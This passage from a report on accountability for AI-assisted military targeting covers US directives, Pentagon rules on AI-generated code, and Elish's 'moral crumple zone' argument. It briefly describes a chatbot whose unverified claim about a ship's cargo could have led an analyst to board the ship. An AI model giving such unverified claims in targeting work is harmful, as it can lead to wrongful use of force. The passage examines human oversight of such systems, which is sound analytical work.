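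The main US document, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires the armed forces to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level for all cases. The directive therefore doesn't always require a person to approve each target.

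The directive is stricter about whether people understand the system. The military services must certify that operators have been trained, and review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand a system's capabilities and limitations under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must also verify that its interface, procedures and training have been shown to allow human judgement. This is close to testing the person and machine together, though the directive sets no pass mark. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

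The larger gap is that the Department of Defense directive excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that points out targets as part of a weapon falls under the directive, but a chatbot that drafts an intelligence report almost certainly doesn't. The analyst in the Chinese ship case could have started a boarding without using any system that these training rules cover.

The directive's wording may already have changed. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline in early September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check for a newer version. The department's January 2026 AI strategy is mainly a programme for adopting AI faster, so the directive is more useful to a reviewer who needs a standard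 to work to.

Military doctrine is also moving towards less human involvement. Bloomberg reported in June that the Pentagon had revised its targeting guidance in April without announcing it. According to NDTV's version of the report, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the guidance describes current practice as a human in the loop and foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which can be consistent with the guidance because the AI-initiated actions it describes are in future systems.

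The Pentagon has been more specific about AI-generated code than about AI advice. Under a rule that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input, review it as strictly as human work and record which models they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Changes that affect safety need human approval. A similar rule for intelligence reports would have required the analyst to treat the chatbot's claim about the cargo as unverified.

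The 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents affirms human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It doesn't limit the use of AI in early warning or advice, or require the people in control to know how AI systems used for these purposes fail.

### The last person to touch the controls

If a rule only requires a person to approve the output, that person is the easiest one to blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this often happens when automated systems fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

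Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

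Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's designers had left out a display the operators needed, and managers had kept the reactor running even though they had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Supervisors had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Someone who looked only at the control room would have replaced the operators and left all these faults in place.

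A reviewer with 20 seconds per target is in a similar position, as was the officer who faced a reprimand after the second Patriot shootdown.

### Commanders, buyers and developers

The case for holding people other than the reviewer responsible rests on what they control. A commander or agency head can hire more reviewers, slow the flow of proposals or correct a database, which a reviewer can't do, and also chooses whether to use the system. Buyers decide which tests to demand before they sign a contract. Developers know how their product has failed in the past, and they are often the only ones who know when it changes.

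| Who | What they should answer for |
|---|---|
| Developer | Disclosing known failures, test results and changes to the model |
| Buyer | Testing the system on realistic cases, and settling who checks the age of the data |
| Commander or agency head | Providing enough reviewers and time, and stopping use when conditions require it |
| Reviewer | Opening the evidence, reporting doubts and refusing when the evidence is too weak |

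Developers can object that they don't control how customers use their products. Palantir takes this position on the data behind the Minab strike. The objection is reasonable if the customer knew that nobody else was checking the data. It is much weaker if the developer knew that customers were relying on a check the software didn't perform and didn't correct them. A contract that names the person responsible for each check would prevent much of this dispute.

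Commanders are already responsible for their orders, but official texts say little about what that means when the advice was wrong. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 keeps commanders at every level personally accountable for ensuring that AI doesn't censor speech, embed ideological bias or enable unauthorised surveillance. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares allied policies on AI-aided targeting and ends with five draft procedures for individual units, because formal doctrine doesn't yet provide them.

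### Why the reviewer still has to answer for something

If all the blame for a wrong approval went to the reviewers' superiors, reviewers would have less reason to open the manifest. The third Wharton experiment is consistent with this, since payment and feedback together led people to reject more wrong advice, but a small bonus is a very different incentive from the threat of a court martial.

There is also a moral reason to hold a named individual responsible for each approval. Otherwise, the families of people killed in a mistaken strike may find that the developer blames the data, the commander blames the software and the reviewer blames the workload. Each may be partly right, but nobody answers for the deaths. A reviewer who wants to refuse approval can also use this responsibility as a strong argument against a superior who is in a hurry.

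The case for disciplining an individual reviewer is convincing only if the reviewer had a real chance to do better. An inquiry can check whether the reviewer had access to the evidence, enough time to read it, training on this kind of error and the authority to refuse. If the reviewer had all of these and approved a strike without opening the file, discipline is fair. If any was missing, the inquiry should examine whoever failed to provide it.

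Test results make this judgement less arbitrary. Suppose 19 of 20 reviewers catch a planted error within the normal time limit. A colleague who misses the same error in live work, without having opened the relevant document, has fallen well below what reviewers can do in the time allowed. If only 5 of the 20 catch it, punishing whoever was on duty would not make the next reviewer more likely to notice it.

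The same results document the commander's responsibility before anything goes wrong. A commander who learns that reviewers miss 15 of 60 seeded errors, and still puts the system into service, has accepted that about a quarter of its errors will get past the review. That may be the right decision if the alternative is worse. The commander should sign a statement that gives the measured rate, the reason for accepting it and the date of the next test. After a mistaken strike, investigators would then have a record of the commander's decision as well as the reviewer's approval.
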